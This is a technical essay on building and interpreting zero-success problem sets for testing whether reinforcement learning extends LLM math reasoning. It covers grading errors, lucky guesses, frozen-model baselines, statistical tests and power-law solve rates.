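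Their better argument is about compute. Across the 21 models, the share of the union set that a model solves grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling adds about the same number of solved problems but takes twice as much compute as the doubling before it. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 attempts would take as much compute as all the attempts so far, and would remove about as many problems as going from 512 to 1,024 did. The team saw early signs that the curves were flattening, and the trained models were also adding few new solutions by then.

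However, a logarithmic curve has no natural stopping point, because the total keeps rising even as each additional attempt adds less. The curves give no evidence that problems still unsolved after 1,024 attempts differ in kind from those first solved at attempt 700. 1,024 attempts is a reasonable limit, but a group with ten times the budget could equally justify a larger one.

### Why the set belongs to one model and ages with it

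Whether a problem belongs in a zero-success set depends on the model, and larger models don't always fail on fewer problems. Qwen3-8B-Base failed on 116 of the MATH-Beyond problems, while the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base failed on 112. The set can also change with the prompt, the sampling settings or the token limit, so an experimenter who changes any of these has to run the base model again.

The set is also smaller for newer models. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B gives 151 problems, while starting from Qwen3-8B gives 52. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect that larger open models would also fail on some of these problems, but they lacked the resources to check.

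A zero-success set can also become outdated because later models may have trained on its problems. The problems in MATH-Beyond come from collections that people use to train models, and the benchmark and its answers are public. Wu and colleagues, for instance, added about 500 DAPO problems to the training data for Reasoning Cache. Their base model had never solved these problems, and some of them may also be in MATH-Beyond. Anyone who trains on DAPO-Math-17K or DeepScaleR and then tests on MATH-Beyond has to remove the shared problems from the training data first, or the model may be tested on problems it was trained on.

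For these reasons, the procedure will probably stay useful longer than any particular list of problems. A group with a new base model can use that model to screen a recent collection, check the answer keys with a stronger model, and run the long filter on the remaining problems.

### Hard for the model, moderate for people

The remaining problems appear to be only moderately hard for humans. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had GPT-5 rate their difficulty by comparing them with examples that already had ratings, and the median was 4 out of 10. In the intersection set, where all 11 base models failed, the highest rating was 6.5. The ratings are rough, since the problem that appears twice in the sample got 6.0 one time and 4.5 the other. But errors of that size would not make a typical problem as hard as the hardest olympiad problems.

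The way the set was built partly explains this. The candidates were school competition problems, the answer-key check removed those that frontier models could not solve, and no filter selected for human difficulty. The Omni-MATH set starts at a difficulty rating of 5 because Qu and colleagues chose that range.

The sample problems suggest another part. One, which GPT-5 rated 1.5, is to count the triangles with corners on a 26-by-26 grid of points and an area greater than 300. The largest possible area is 312.5, so a person soon sees that the triangle must fill nearly half the square, and the rest is careful counting. Another, rated 3.5, is the letter puzzle PURPLE − COMET = TEAM, in which each letter stands for a different digit. A patient person can work through the cases by hand.

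Such problems take little insight but many steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If a solution needs 200 steps and a model gets each one right 96% of the time without correcting its mistakes, it will succeed about once in 3,500 attempts. It would then have about a 75% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. This would explain how a model can repeatedly fail a problem rated easy, but no one has shown that it accounts for most of MATH-Beyond.

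The mix of problems also affects which methods look good. Wu and colleagues expect Reasoning Cache to help least on problems that require a long search, because a short summary can't list everything the model has already tried. Their method would therefore do better on a set of problems that need a few separate ideas than on one full of counting and case-checking.

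## False zeros and lucky successes

A problem can end up in a zero-success set even though the base model can solve it. One cause is sampling error, which more attempts reduce. But more attempts don't help if the verifier rejects the way the model writes its answers, the answer key is wrong, the token limit stops every solution early, or the prompt leads the model to answer badly, because these faults can affect every attempt. The verifier can also wrongly count a problem as solved when the model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

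### Correct answers marked wrong

Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined a DeepSeek model's reasoning on part of the NuminaMath collection and found seven ways in which marking programs misjudge answers.

| Failure | Answer key | What the model writes | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid values | 5 or 13 | 5 or 13 | Reads only one value |
| Correct value comes last | 150 | 50, then 100, then 150 | Takes an earlier value |
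| Correct value comes first | 42 | 42, later 84 | Takes the later value |
| Correction | 25 | 20, corrected to 25 | Keeps the first value |
| Different order | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 3, 4 | Insists on the order in the key |
| Missing label | 4 | 4 in a box, without "Answer:" | Finds no answer |
| Option letter only | C) 1000 | C | Requires the letter and the value |

A missing label can produce a false zero. Suppose the grading program searches for the word "Answer:" but the model always puts its result in a box without that word. The program finds nothing to compare with the key, so it marks all 1,024 attempts wrong, even correct ones.

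Corrections are harder to mark. If a model boxes 20 and then corrects it to 25, a program that takes the first boxed value marks the response wrong. Taking the last value fixes this case, but gives no credit to a model that boxes the correct 42 and later boxes 84. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would accept any correct boxed answer. This gives credit even when the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but it is the safer rule for building a zero-success set because it keeps out problems the model may be able to solve. The changed model and its fresh baseline then need the same rule, or a difference in marking will look like a difference in ability.

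These failures are common. All eight marking tools the team compared were prone to rejecting an option letter given without its value, and seven were prone to rejecting the right numbers in a different order. TRL, a library for training language models, was vulnerable to six of the seven failures. Restricting MATH-Beyond to whole-number answers and dropping multiple-choice questions avoids three of these failures.

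Problems with whole-number answers can still produce false zeros. In one MATH-Beyond problem that all 21 models failed, the task is to estimate the number of safe walking patterns for a six-legged animal. The answer key is exactly 1,416,528, so a model that takes the wording literally and gives a close estimate gets no credit.

An experimenter can check for marking failures by searching all the attempts at a zero-scoring problem for the value in the answer key and reading the ones that contain it. This takes little time because the attempts already exist.

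### Wrong answer keys

A small slip can make an answer key wrong. The largest answer in MATH-Beyond, for example, is 1,000,000,000,004, which would look just as plausible with one zero missing.

Asking a stronger model to reproduce the answer catches most such errors. Another check, which takes less compute, is to look at the base model's most common answer in the filter run. If 600 of 1,024 attempts agree on a value that differs from the key, either the key is wrong or the model keeps making the same mistake, and someone should work through the problem. This check catches easy problems that are in the set only because of a wrong key, but it misses wrong keys on problems that are hard for the model, because its answers to those will be scattered.

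### Attempts cut off by the token limit

A model that runs out of tokens before giving an answer fails the problem, even if its reasoning was promising. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B once on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished 11 attempts and got them all right, for a score of 36.7%. It was still reasoning at the limit on the other 19 and got none of them right. On 200 older AIME problems, it got 96.5% of its finished attempts right and 11.5% of its unfinished ones.

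The model might not have solved the other 19 even with a higher limit. It probably finishes easier problems sooner, so its accuracy on those is a poor guide to the rest. Distilled models like this one also sometimes repeat themselves until the tokens run out. Oladri and colleagues think that more tokens would not help such attempts, but they tested no limit above 10,000 and accept that some might have finished. They always took the most likely next token, although DeepSeek advises against this because it can cause repetition. With ordinary random sampling, some of the 19 attempts might have finished within the same limit.

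Experimenters can check for this by recording how each attempt ended. If most attempts at a problem hit the token limit, they can double it, run the problem again, and read a few attempts to see whether the model is making progress or looping. A thousand finished attempts with wrong answers are much stronger evidence that a model can't solve a problem than a thousand unfinished attempts. In one test of trained models, a stricter rule applies, and a problem counts only if the base model finished every attempt. Some models can process only a few thousand tokens at once, so the limit can't be raised beyond that. For these models, "never solved" covers only solutions short enough to fit.

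### Prompts that fail to draw out an ability

The wording around a problem can matter as much as the problem itself, especially for a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first one or two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, they used a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42.2% to 77.9% under one prompt, and from 35.2% to 73.6% under another. A similar opening raised Olmo-3-32B's accuracy from 46.0% to 91.5%. Gains for other models were often smaller, such as 14.4 percentage points for Qwen3-14B with the opening "Alright,".

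In one problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of the school, and the task is to find the total number of students. When Olmo's response began with "Answer", it immediately gave the wrong answer, 1,002. When the response began with "Okay", Olmo reasoned for 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1,251.

The likely reason is that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's training data. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. With the opening "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the original data.

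Repeated sampling often produces a good opening without help. Olmo-3-7B begins 28% of its answers with "Okay" on its own, and the gain from supplying that opening shrinks from 35.7 points at one attempt to 1.4 points at 16. But sometimes supplying the opening still helps after many attempts. SmolLM3-3B solved 54.6% of a set of grade-school problems within 16 attempts, and 95.7% when each answer began with a blank line and "The". For Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024, the opening "Alright," raised pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%. The model uses this opening on its own in only about 4% of answers. If it solves a problem 5% of the time after "Alright," and never otherwise, its overall solve rate is 0.2%, and there is about a 60% chance that all 256 of 256 attempts will fail.

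Llama-3.1-8B did even worse. With one prompt, the marking program could not extract an answer from 94% of its attempts at MATH-500, and only 0.5% were correct. With four worked examples in the prompt, it got 18.7% right. Filtering with the first prompt would put many problems that this model can solve into the zero-success set.

Training can look like extrapolation when it has only taught the model to begin its answers differently. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B would open with "Okay" from 14% to 65%. They then had one model write the opening and the other continue. The untrained model scored 77.7% on MATH-500 when it continued from the trained model's openings, compared with 75.1% for the trained model alone. The trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued from the untrained model's openings. Almost all of the training's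 benefit on this test therefore came from the first few words. MATH-500 is not a zero-success set, but the same change in openings could lead a model to solve problems in one.

The remedy is to run the filter with several prompts, including at least one with worked examples, and keep only the problems that the model fails under every prompt. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples so that both models in each comparison saw the same prompt. This isolates the effect of training but can understate the base model's ability.

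Wang and colleagues also found a way to choose an opening without an answer key. They take 20 openings that the model is likely to write, sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening, and choose the opening whose answers agree most. That takes 9,600 attempts, about 5% of the number each model made in the final stage of MATH-Beyond. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening came within 1.1 percentage points of the best of the 500 they tested. They found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B, but worked examples helped it, so both methods are worth trying.

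### Right answers by luck

Whole-number answers are easy to mark, but they are also easier to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that ignored the question and picked one of these numbers at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Its chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

On a 30-problem AIME, this program would appear to solve about 19 problems. Its chance of getting each problem right is 23% with 256 attempts and 1.6% with 16, so luck matters most at the large values of k that experimenters use to look for a model's limits.

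Real guesses are not uniform. A model that reasons badly still combines the numbers in the question, and usually ends with a value of roughly plausible size. It may also have memorized the answer from its training data. When a natural mistake happens to lead to the correct answer, that answer is much more likely than one in 1,000. Other correct answers are so unlikely that no realistic number of attempts would produce them. The 64% figure shows how large the effect could be, but it isn't an estimate for any actual model.

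*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of Qwen2.5-32B reaching correct answers through wrong reasoning. In one AIME 2024 problem, the task is to find the greatest number that is less than the squared length of one diagonal for every rhombus with its corners on a given hyperbola and its centre at the origin. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square. It then placed a corner at (a/2, a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal, which is too far from the centre by a factor of √2. The first mistake alone would have given 960, but the second halved this to 480, the correct answer.

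Other examples look more like memory. On a problem about a point inside a tetrahedron, the model set up a determinant with several wrong entries, wrote "After calculating the values", and gave the correct answer of 104 without calculating anything. The problem is from AIME 2024, which took place before Qwen2.5 was released, so the model may have seen it. Oladri and colleagues suspect memory for a similar reason. When they repeated their run on older AIME problems, 6.6% of the unfinished attempts still counted as correct, while none of the 19 unfinished attempts did on AIME 2025, which was held after the training data ended. This is weak evidence, because even at a 6.6% success rate, all 19 attempts would fail about 27% of the time.

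Yue and colleagues checked by hand how much luck contributed to their results. They took the grade-school problems that a model solved in at least one attempt but in fewer than 5% of them, and read the reasoning behind the right answers. The base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. On AIME 2024, it reasoned soundly at least once on five of six problems, leaving aside one unclear case. These samples are small, but they show that success at large k is not all luck. Programming problems offer another check, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by guesswork.

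### Marking the reasoning as well

Wen and colleagues proposed a score called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. It uses the same formula as pass@k, with fewer successes. Suppose three of ten attempts reach the right answer, but only one of them uses sound reasoning. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) ≈ 0.92, while CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.5.

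In a comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, the base model caught up with the trained one under ordinary pass@k as k grew, and sometimes overtook it. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and another easier test, where the base model soon found sound solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers.

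Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read, so they used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. They ran it three times on each solution and reported results under three rules, which counted the reasoning as correct if at least one, most, or all of the runs judged it correct. They also checked some of the model's verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

At large k, even a fairly accurate judge can mislead. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer in 20 of 1,024 attempts, always by bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts bad reasoning 10% of the time. If one favourable reading out of three is enough, at least one bad solution will almost certainly pass. Requiring all three readings to agree cuts that chance to 2% if the judge's mistakes are independent. But if the judge makes the same mistake each time it reads the same solution, the chance is still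 88%. Three readings by one model are unlikely to be fully independent.

Mistakes of this kind inflate the base model's score, so they can't explain why it scored lower, but correct solutions that the judge wrongly rejected could. The judge's instructions list missing steps as an error, so it may reject a correct but terse solution, which would favour a trained model that writes out more of its reasoning. This may partly explain why the results seem less favourable to base models than the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, though those checks covered only a few problems.

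*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives independent evidence that models are poor at this kind of judging. Human annotators checked solutions step by step for skipped reasoning and for logical, calculation and conceptual errors. GPT-4o and two large open models did poorly at finding the flawed solutions the annotators had identified. These models are older than the judge used for CoT-Pass@K, so the result is a warning about the method but doesn't measure that judge's accuracy. The annotations also showed that flawed solutions inflate pass@k more than other scores, which makes sense because pass@k counts a problem as solved if even one attempt reaches the right answer by luck.

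Training that rewards only final answers can reinforce luck too. Wen and colleagues prove that such training makes sound reasoning more likely on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than bad reasoning does. But if a model never reasons soundly about a problem, every rewarded attempt is lucky. They also tracked training on questions that Qwen2.5-32B had failed in all 64 attempts. The share of attempts with right answers rose faster than the share of right answers backed by sound reasoning. A trained model's first success on a zero-success problem may therefore come only from better guessing.

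Zero-success sets are small enough for people to read the successful solutions. Frequent success on a problem is unlikely to come from random guessing, since guessing uniformly between 0 and 999 gives about one success in 1,024 attempts, and five or more only 0.4% of the time. But a model can repeat a mistake that happens to give the right answer, so someone still has to read the reasoning.

### How guessing changes the set

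Guessing also affects which problems enter a zero-success set, because the filter discards any problem that the base model guesses correctly. If the chance of a lucky guess is one in 1,000, a filter of 1,024 attempts discards 64% of the problems that the model can't really solve. The size of the set is therefore an underestimate of how many problems are beyond the model, and the problems left in it tend to have answers that are hard to guess.

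MATH-Beyond shows signs of this. Half of the benchmark's answers are 408 or lower, but of ten sample problems that all 11 base models failed, eight have answers above 999 and the lowest is 436. Guessing may not be the only reason, since long counting problems tend to have large answers and are also hard for models. In one analysis, Yue and colleagues removed guessable problems, which cut AIME 2024 from 30 problems to 18.

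This bias makes later successes more convincing, because a changed model is unlikely to guess an answer such as 12,066. But it also leaves few problems with small answers in the set, even ones the base model never solves by sound reasoning, so a method's improvement on those problems counts for little. Some guessable problems will also remain. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing the answer, 36% of such problems pass the filter, and the changed model has a 64% chance of guessing each one in another 1,024 attempts. The unchanged model has the same chance, so giving it another 1,024 attempts per problem shows roughly how many successes to expect from luck alone.

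## What zero successes in hundreds of attempts shows

A base model may fail every attempt at a problem even after the experimenter has ruled out marking errors, wrong answer keys, short token limits and bad prompts. These failures limit how high the model's solve rate can be, but they don't show that it is zero.

### An upper bound on the solve rate

A model with solve rate p fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. This probability falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when

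p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The 95% upper bound on the solve rate p is the rate at which a run of k failures would happen 5% of the time. At any higher rate, such a run would be less likely. When k is large, the bound is close to 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the solve rate | Average attempts per success at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | 11 |
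| 128 | 2.3% | 43 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 86 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 342 |

These bounds are loose. A model whose solve rate is at the bound has a 5% chance of failing the first k attempts and a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next k. So a model that has failed 256 times could still be very likely to succeed in another 256 attempts. Halving the bound takes twice as many attempts, and showing that a solve rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures.

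The 95% applies to a single problem chosen before the run. It does not apply to problems selected because the model failed every attempt. If the model's solve rate is 2.3% on every one of 1,000 problems, and an experimenter keeps those with no successes in 128 attempts, about 50 will be kept by chance.

The experimenter also cannot add up the failures across a zero-success set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 41 problems that none of 11 base models solved, and each model failed a total of 41,984 attempts at them. The team chose those problems because every attempt had failed, so the total would have been all failures whatever the solve rates were. It therefore doesn't support the average solve rate below one in 10,000 that the formula would give.

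Failures can be added up across problems when the problems are grouped by something other than the outcome. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped arithmetic problems by number base, operation and number of digits, and gave each model 32 attempts at each of 50 problems per group. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed every attempt at multiplying seven-digit numbers in base 7. Those 1,600 failures put its average solve rate across the 50 problems below 0.19%, while the 32 failures on any one problem are consistent with a rate of up to 8.9%. Liu and colleagues don't treat such failures as a permanent limit, and each attempt had only 10,240 tokens.

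### What selection does to the next result

An invented example shows how filtering out solved problems misleads. A model has a solve rate of 0 on 100 candidate problems and 0.005 on another 100. The experimenter makes 256 attempts at each problem, keeps the problems with no successes, and then runs the unchanged model on them for another 256 attempts each.

| | Solve rate 0 | Solve rate 0.005 | Total |
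|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Unsolved in the filter run | 100 | 28 | 128 |
| Then solved in 256 fresh attempts | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The model has now solved 20 (16%) of the 128 problems that it failed on every attempt in the first run. If the experimenter had trained the model between the two runs, those 20 would look like new abilities even if the training had done nothing.

The 20 problems got into the set because the model was unlucky in the filter run, and its luck was ordinary in the next run. If the model has probability s of solving a problem in one run, the chance that it misses the problem in the first run and solves it in the second, producing a false gain, is s(1 − s). This chance is highest, at 25%, when s is one half, which for runs of 256 attempts means a solve rate of about 0.27% per attempt. False gains are less likely on easier problems, which the model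 usually solves in the first run, and on much harder ones, which it usually misses in both.

A filter that uses fewer attempts than the later test lets in far more problems the model can sometimes solve. Reinforcement learning programs often make only eight attempts per problem at each step. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem with a 99% chance of being solved within 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of going unsolved in eight.

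The right comparison is therefore with a fresh baseline, not with the zero successes in the filtering run. In the example, the fresh baseline solves 20 of the 128 problems, so a method that solves 30 has gained about ten. Removing those 20 problems leaves a cleaner set of 108, but this set needs another baseline because the first one has become part of the filter. About eight of the 108 still have a solve rate of 0.005, and a third run of the unchanged model would solve five or six of them.

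### An unchanged model that seems to improve

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a real model in *Phantom Gains*. They gave Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of the 60 problems in AIME 2025 and 2026, then repeated the test without any training in between. In this frozen-model control, an unchanged model goes through every step that a trained model would, so any gain must come from the measurement.

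The first run left 25 problems unsolved, and the second run solved seven of them. This gives an expansion rate of 0.280 by the usual definition, even though the model had learned nothing.

One of the seven problems concerns random subsets of the divisors of 2025. Xu and colleagues attribute the model's failures to dividing by 32,767 instead of 32,768, although the failed attempt they print also has the wrong numerator. The model got both numbers right in one of 128 attempts. A version trained on a stronger model's solutions later solved the same problem in 49 of 128 attempts. Under a rule that requires only one success, both results count as expansion.

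All seven false gains were single successes, so requiring two successes would remove every false gain in this comparison. But the study also trained several models, and each training run began with its own evaluation of the untrained model, giving 11 independent evaluations in all. Using any one as "before" and any other as "after" gives 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself.

| Successes required in 128 attempts | False expansion rate, first comparison | All 110 comparisons | Highest of the 110 |
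|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.176 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.040 |

Two successes can easily be luck. If the solve rate is 1%, the model has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts in the first run, and a 37% chance of at least two successes in the second. Requiring five successes nearly eliminates false gains but also misses real ones. A model whose solve rate rises from zero to 2% would reach five successes in 128 attempts only about 12% of the time. The right threshold also varies between tests. On a sample of 200 MATH-500 problems, requiring two successes left a false expansion rate of 0.128.

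An experimenter could calculate the false rate from estimated solve rates instead of measuring it. Xu and colleagues did this for the two-success rule and got 0.044 or 0.049, depending on the method, compared with the measured 0.058. The simpler calculation gives a low result partly because it assigns a solve rate of exactly zero to any problem with no observed success.

A measured control can also reveal faults that no such calculation includes. When the team ran the frozen model twice at a temperature of zero, which should produce the same answers both times, 15 of the 200 MATH-500 problems changed between right and wrong. Most of these changes came from the server processing many requests together, which slightly alters the rounding. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time reduced the number of changes from 16 to 4.

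The control needs repeating too. Xu and colleagues recalculated the two-success rate from every subset of their 11 evaluations. With four evaluations, as in a study of three trained models and one frozen control, the estimate ranged from 0.022 to 0.098. With nine, it stayed within 0.02 of the 0.058 estimated from all 11. Nine may still be too few, however, because any two subsets of nine share at least seven evaluations, which keeps their estimates close. Estimates from new sets of nine evaluations would probably vary more.

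### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

A better remedy is to drop the threshold and calculate, for each problem, how likely the new successes would be if the chance of success per attempt had not changed. The two runs would then form one long series of attempts, and any success would be equally likely to fall anywhere in it.

Yuan and colleagues work this out for two runs of 256 attempts. If there is one success in total, it falls in the second run half the time, so it is hardly evidence of a change. The probability that c successes all fall in the second run is

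C(256, c) / C(512, c)

which is slightly less than 1/2^c. It is 25% for two successes, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven. In one of their experiments, a partly trained model solved 70 of 265 problems that its base model had failed in 256 attempts. On 43 of the 70 it had a single success, and on only three did it have five or more.

Xu and colleagues make the test more sensitive by enlarging the baseline. Their method has three steps.

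1. Pool all the attempts by the untrained model. Eleven evaluations of 128 attempts give 1,408 per problem, and every trained model faces the same baseline.
2. For each problem, compare the trained model's successes in 128 attempts with the pooled count, using Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The test is one-sided, meaning that it looks only for increases.
3. Adjust for the number of problems tested, so that chance results don't pile up.

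The second step works like the calculation above, but with unequal runs. The trained model's 128 attempts are one twelfth of the 1,536 in total. If the baseline has no successes and the trained model has one, the chance of that success falling in the new attempts is 8.3%. For two successes it is

(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) ≈ 0.69%

and for three it is 0.06%. Two successes against the pooled baseline are therefore about as convincing as seven in the comparison of equal runs. The test also works when the baseline is above zero. If the untrained model had succeeded once in its 1,408 attempts, two successes by the trained model would have a probability of 2.0%.

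The third step is necessary because 60 tests at the 5% level could produce up to three false detections on average. The team uses a procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of detections that are false. It sorts the 60 probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/60, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/60, and so on. It then finds the last probability that falls below its limit, and counts the problem with that probability and all those before it as detections.

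To check the whole method, the team treated each of the 11 evaluations in turn as the trained model and tested it against the other ten. None of the 11 checks produced a detection. By the bound from the start of this section, the true chance of a false detection could still be as high as 24% per evaluation, based on 11 trials, or 0.45% per problem tested, based on 660.

Pooling assumes that all the evaluations measured the same solve rates, which isn't certain when a hosted service runs the model at different times. The variation between the 11 evaluations was 0.97 times what chance alone predicts, so the assumption seems safe here.

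The larger baseline also leaves fewer problems with zero successes. Three of the single evaluations left 25, 21 and 22 problems unsolved, but only ten remained unsolved after all 1,408 attempts.

### How small a gain the test can find

A test that detects nothing is informative only if it would probably have detected a real gain. Xu and colleagues calculated this probability, called the test's power, for problems the untrained model never solved. The trained model makes 128 attempts in every case.

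| Pooled baseline attempts | Successes needed | Power if the new solve rate is 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7 | 0% | 1% | 46% |
| 384 | 4 | 4% | 25% | 89% |
| 640 | 3 | 14% | 47% | 96% |
| 1,408 | 2 | 37% | 73% | 99% |

With a single baseline run, the test would miss a rise in solve rate from zero to 5% more than half the time. With 11 runs, it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from zero to 2.4%. If the test detects no improvement in a trained model, the model may still have improved on many problems by less than 2.4 percentage points.

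The last row holds only when the trained model has improved on many problems. The adjustment for multiple tests is stricter when there are fewer detections, so two successes (p = 0.69%) count only if at least nine of the 60 problems pass. A model that has improved on only one or two problems needs three successes on each, which raises the solve rate required for 80% power to about 3.3%.

Detecting smaller gains requires more attempts from the baseline as well as the trained model. At a solve rate of 0.5%, the trained model would need about 600 attempts for an 80% chance of at least two successes. But 600 attempts are a much larger share of the total than 128, and the probability that both successes fall among them by chance is 8.9%.

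### Why small sets leave wide intervals

More attempts give a better estimate for each problem, but they don't increase the number of problems tested. If a method solves 30% of a small set, its solve rate on similar problems in general could be very different. The table gives 95% intervals for sets of several sizes.

| Problems in the set | Solved | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
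| 41 | 12 | 18% to 44% |
| 115 | 35 | 23% to 39% |
| 265 | 80 | 25% to 36% |

The first row is for a set the size of the one that remained after 1,408 attempts at AIME, and the second is for a set the size of the MATH-Beyond intersection set. A score of zero is just as hard to interpret. A method that solves none of ten problems could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, and one that solves none of 41 could have a rate as high as 7%.

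Comparing two methods on the same small set is harder still, because problems that both solve or both fail don't show which method is better. Suppose one method solves five problems that the other misses, and the other solves none that the first misses. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen 6.3% of the time. Getting below 5% takes six such problems, more than half of a ten-problem set. On their ten problems, Xu and colleagues found gains on five with one kind of training and on two with another, and they rightly treat the difference as inconclusive.

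These intervals include only the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Training the same model again with different random settings can also change the result. For one method, Xu and colleagues calculated the ratio of problems lost to problems gained, and found that it varied across three training runs about three times as much as expected from the interval for a single run.

Experimenters can collect more problems instead of making more attempts at a few. Filtering with fewer attempts per problem also gives a larger set, but it lets in more problems that the base model can solve. If experimenters run a fresh baseline to measure how often the base model solves the remaining problems, the larger set may well be the better choice.

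### Why no cut-off separates hard from impossible

The evidence suggests that solve rates are spread continuously, rather than split into one group well above zero and another at exactly zero, which a filter with enough attempts could separate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied small Pythia language models on 128 competition mathematics problems. The solve rates clustered near zero and roughly followed a power law, in which the number of problems with a solve rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for some positive constant b. When b is less than 1, the problems become denser as p approaches zero.

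The unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all problems, where p is a problem's solve rate. When k is large, only problems with solve rates around 1/k or lower contribute much to it. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows mathematically that if solve rates follow a power law near zero, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that the converse also holds, so if the unsolved share falls this way, solve rates must follow a power law near zero.

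This has an awkward consequence for filters. If k attempts leave a share proportional to k^(−b), then 2k attempts leave a share proportional to (2k)^(−b). The second run of k attempts therefore solves the following fraction of the problems that survived the first:

1 − (2k)^(−b) / k^(−b) = 1 − 2^(−b)

The fraction of the remaining problems that the second run solves doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With b = 0.3, for example, it is about 19%, whether each run has 128 attempts or 100,000. A longer first run leaves fewer problems unsolved, with lower solve rates, but an equally long fresh run still solves the same fraction of them.

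The AIME results roughly fit this pattern. In the frozen comparisons, a second run of 128 attempts solved 17.6% of the problems the first run left unsolved. If every doubling of the attempts solved the same share, the 23 or so problems unsolved after 128 attempts would fall to about 12 after 1,408. The actual number was ten. With so few problems, this is only a rough check.

Some problems may have a solve rate of exactly zero under the chosen settings. If so, the unsolved share would level off as attempts increase instead of falling toward zero. But the curve can look like a power law over the whole measured range and level off just beyond it, so the measurements alone can't show whether any problems are impossible, or how many.

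A longer filter reduces false gains if the later test stays short. After a filter of n attempts, a fresh run of k attempts solves a fraction 1 − (1 + k/n)^(−b) of the survivors. With b = 0.3, this fraction is about 3.5% when the filter is eight times as long as the test, compared with 19% when the two are equal. The actual figure depends on the model and the problems. Qu and colleagues, also using a ratio of eight to one, measured a fresh baseline of 7.42%.

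## What the test shows for trained models

In 2025, Yue and colleagues started a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to a language model. They tested mathematics and programming models that other groups had trained, and a visual-reasoning model they had trained themselves. They gave each model and its base model the same number of attempts per problem, up to 1,024. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't extend the range of problems a model can solve.

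To follow the change during training, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH and measured its progress on those problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Accuracy more than quadrupled, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of about 58 problems. On 821 similar held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

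### How the curves cross

Two invented problems show how a trained model can become more accurate and still solve fewer problems than its base model at large k. The base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the solve rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers the rate on the second to zero.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
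| 1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 18 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

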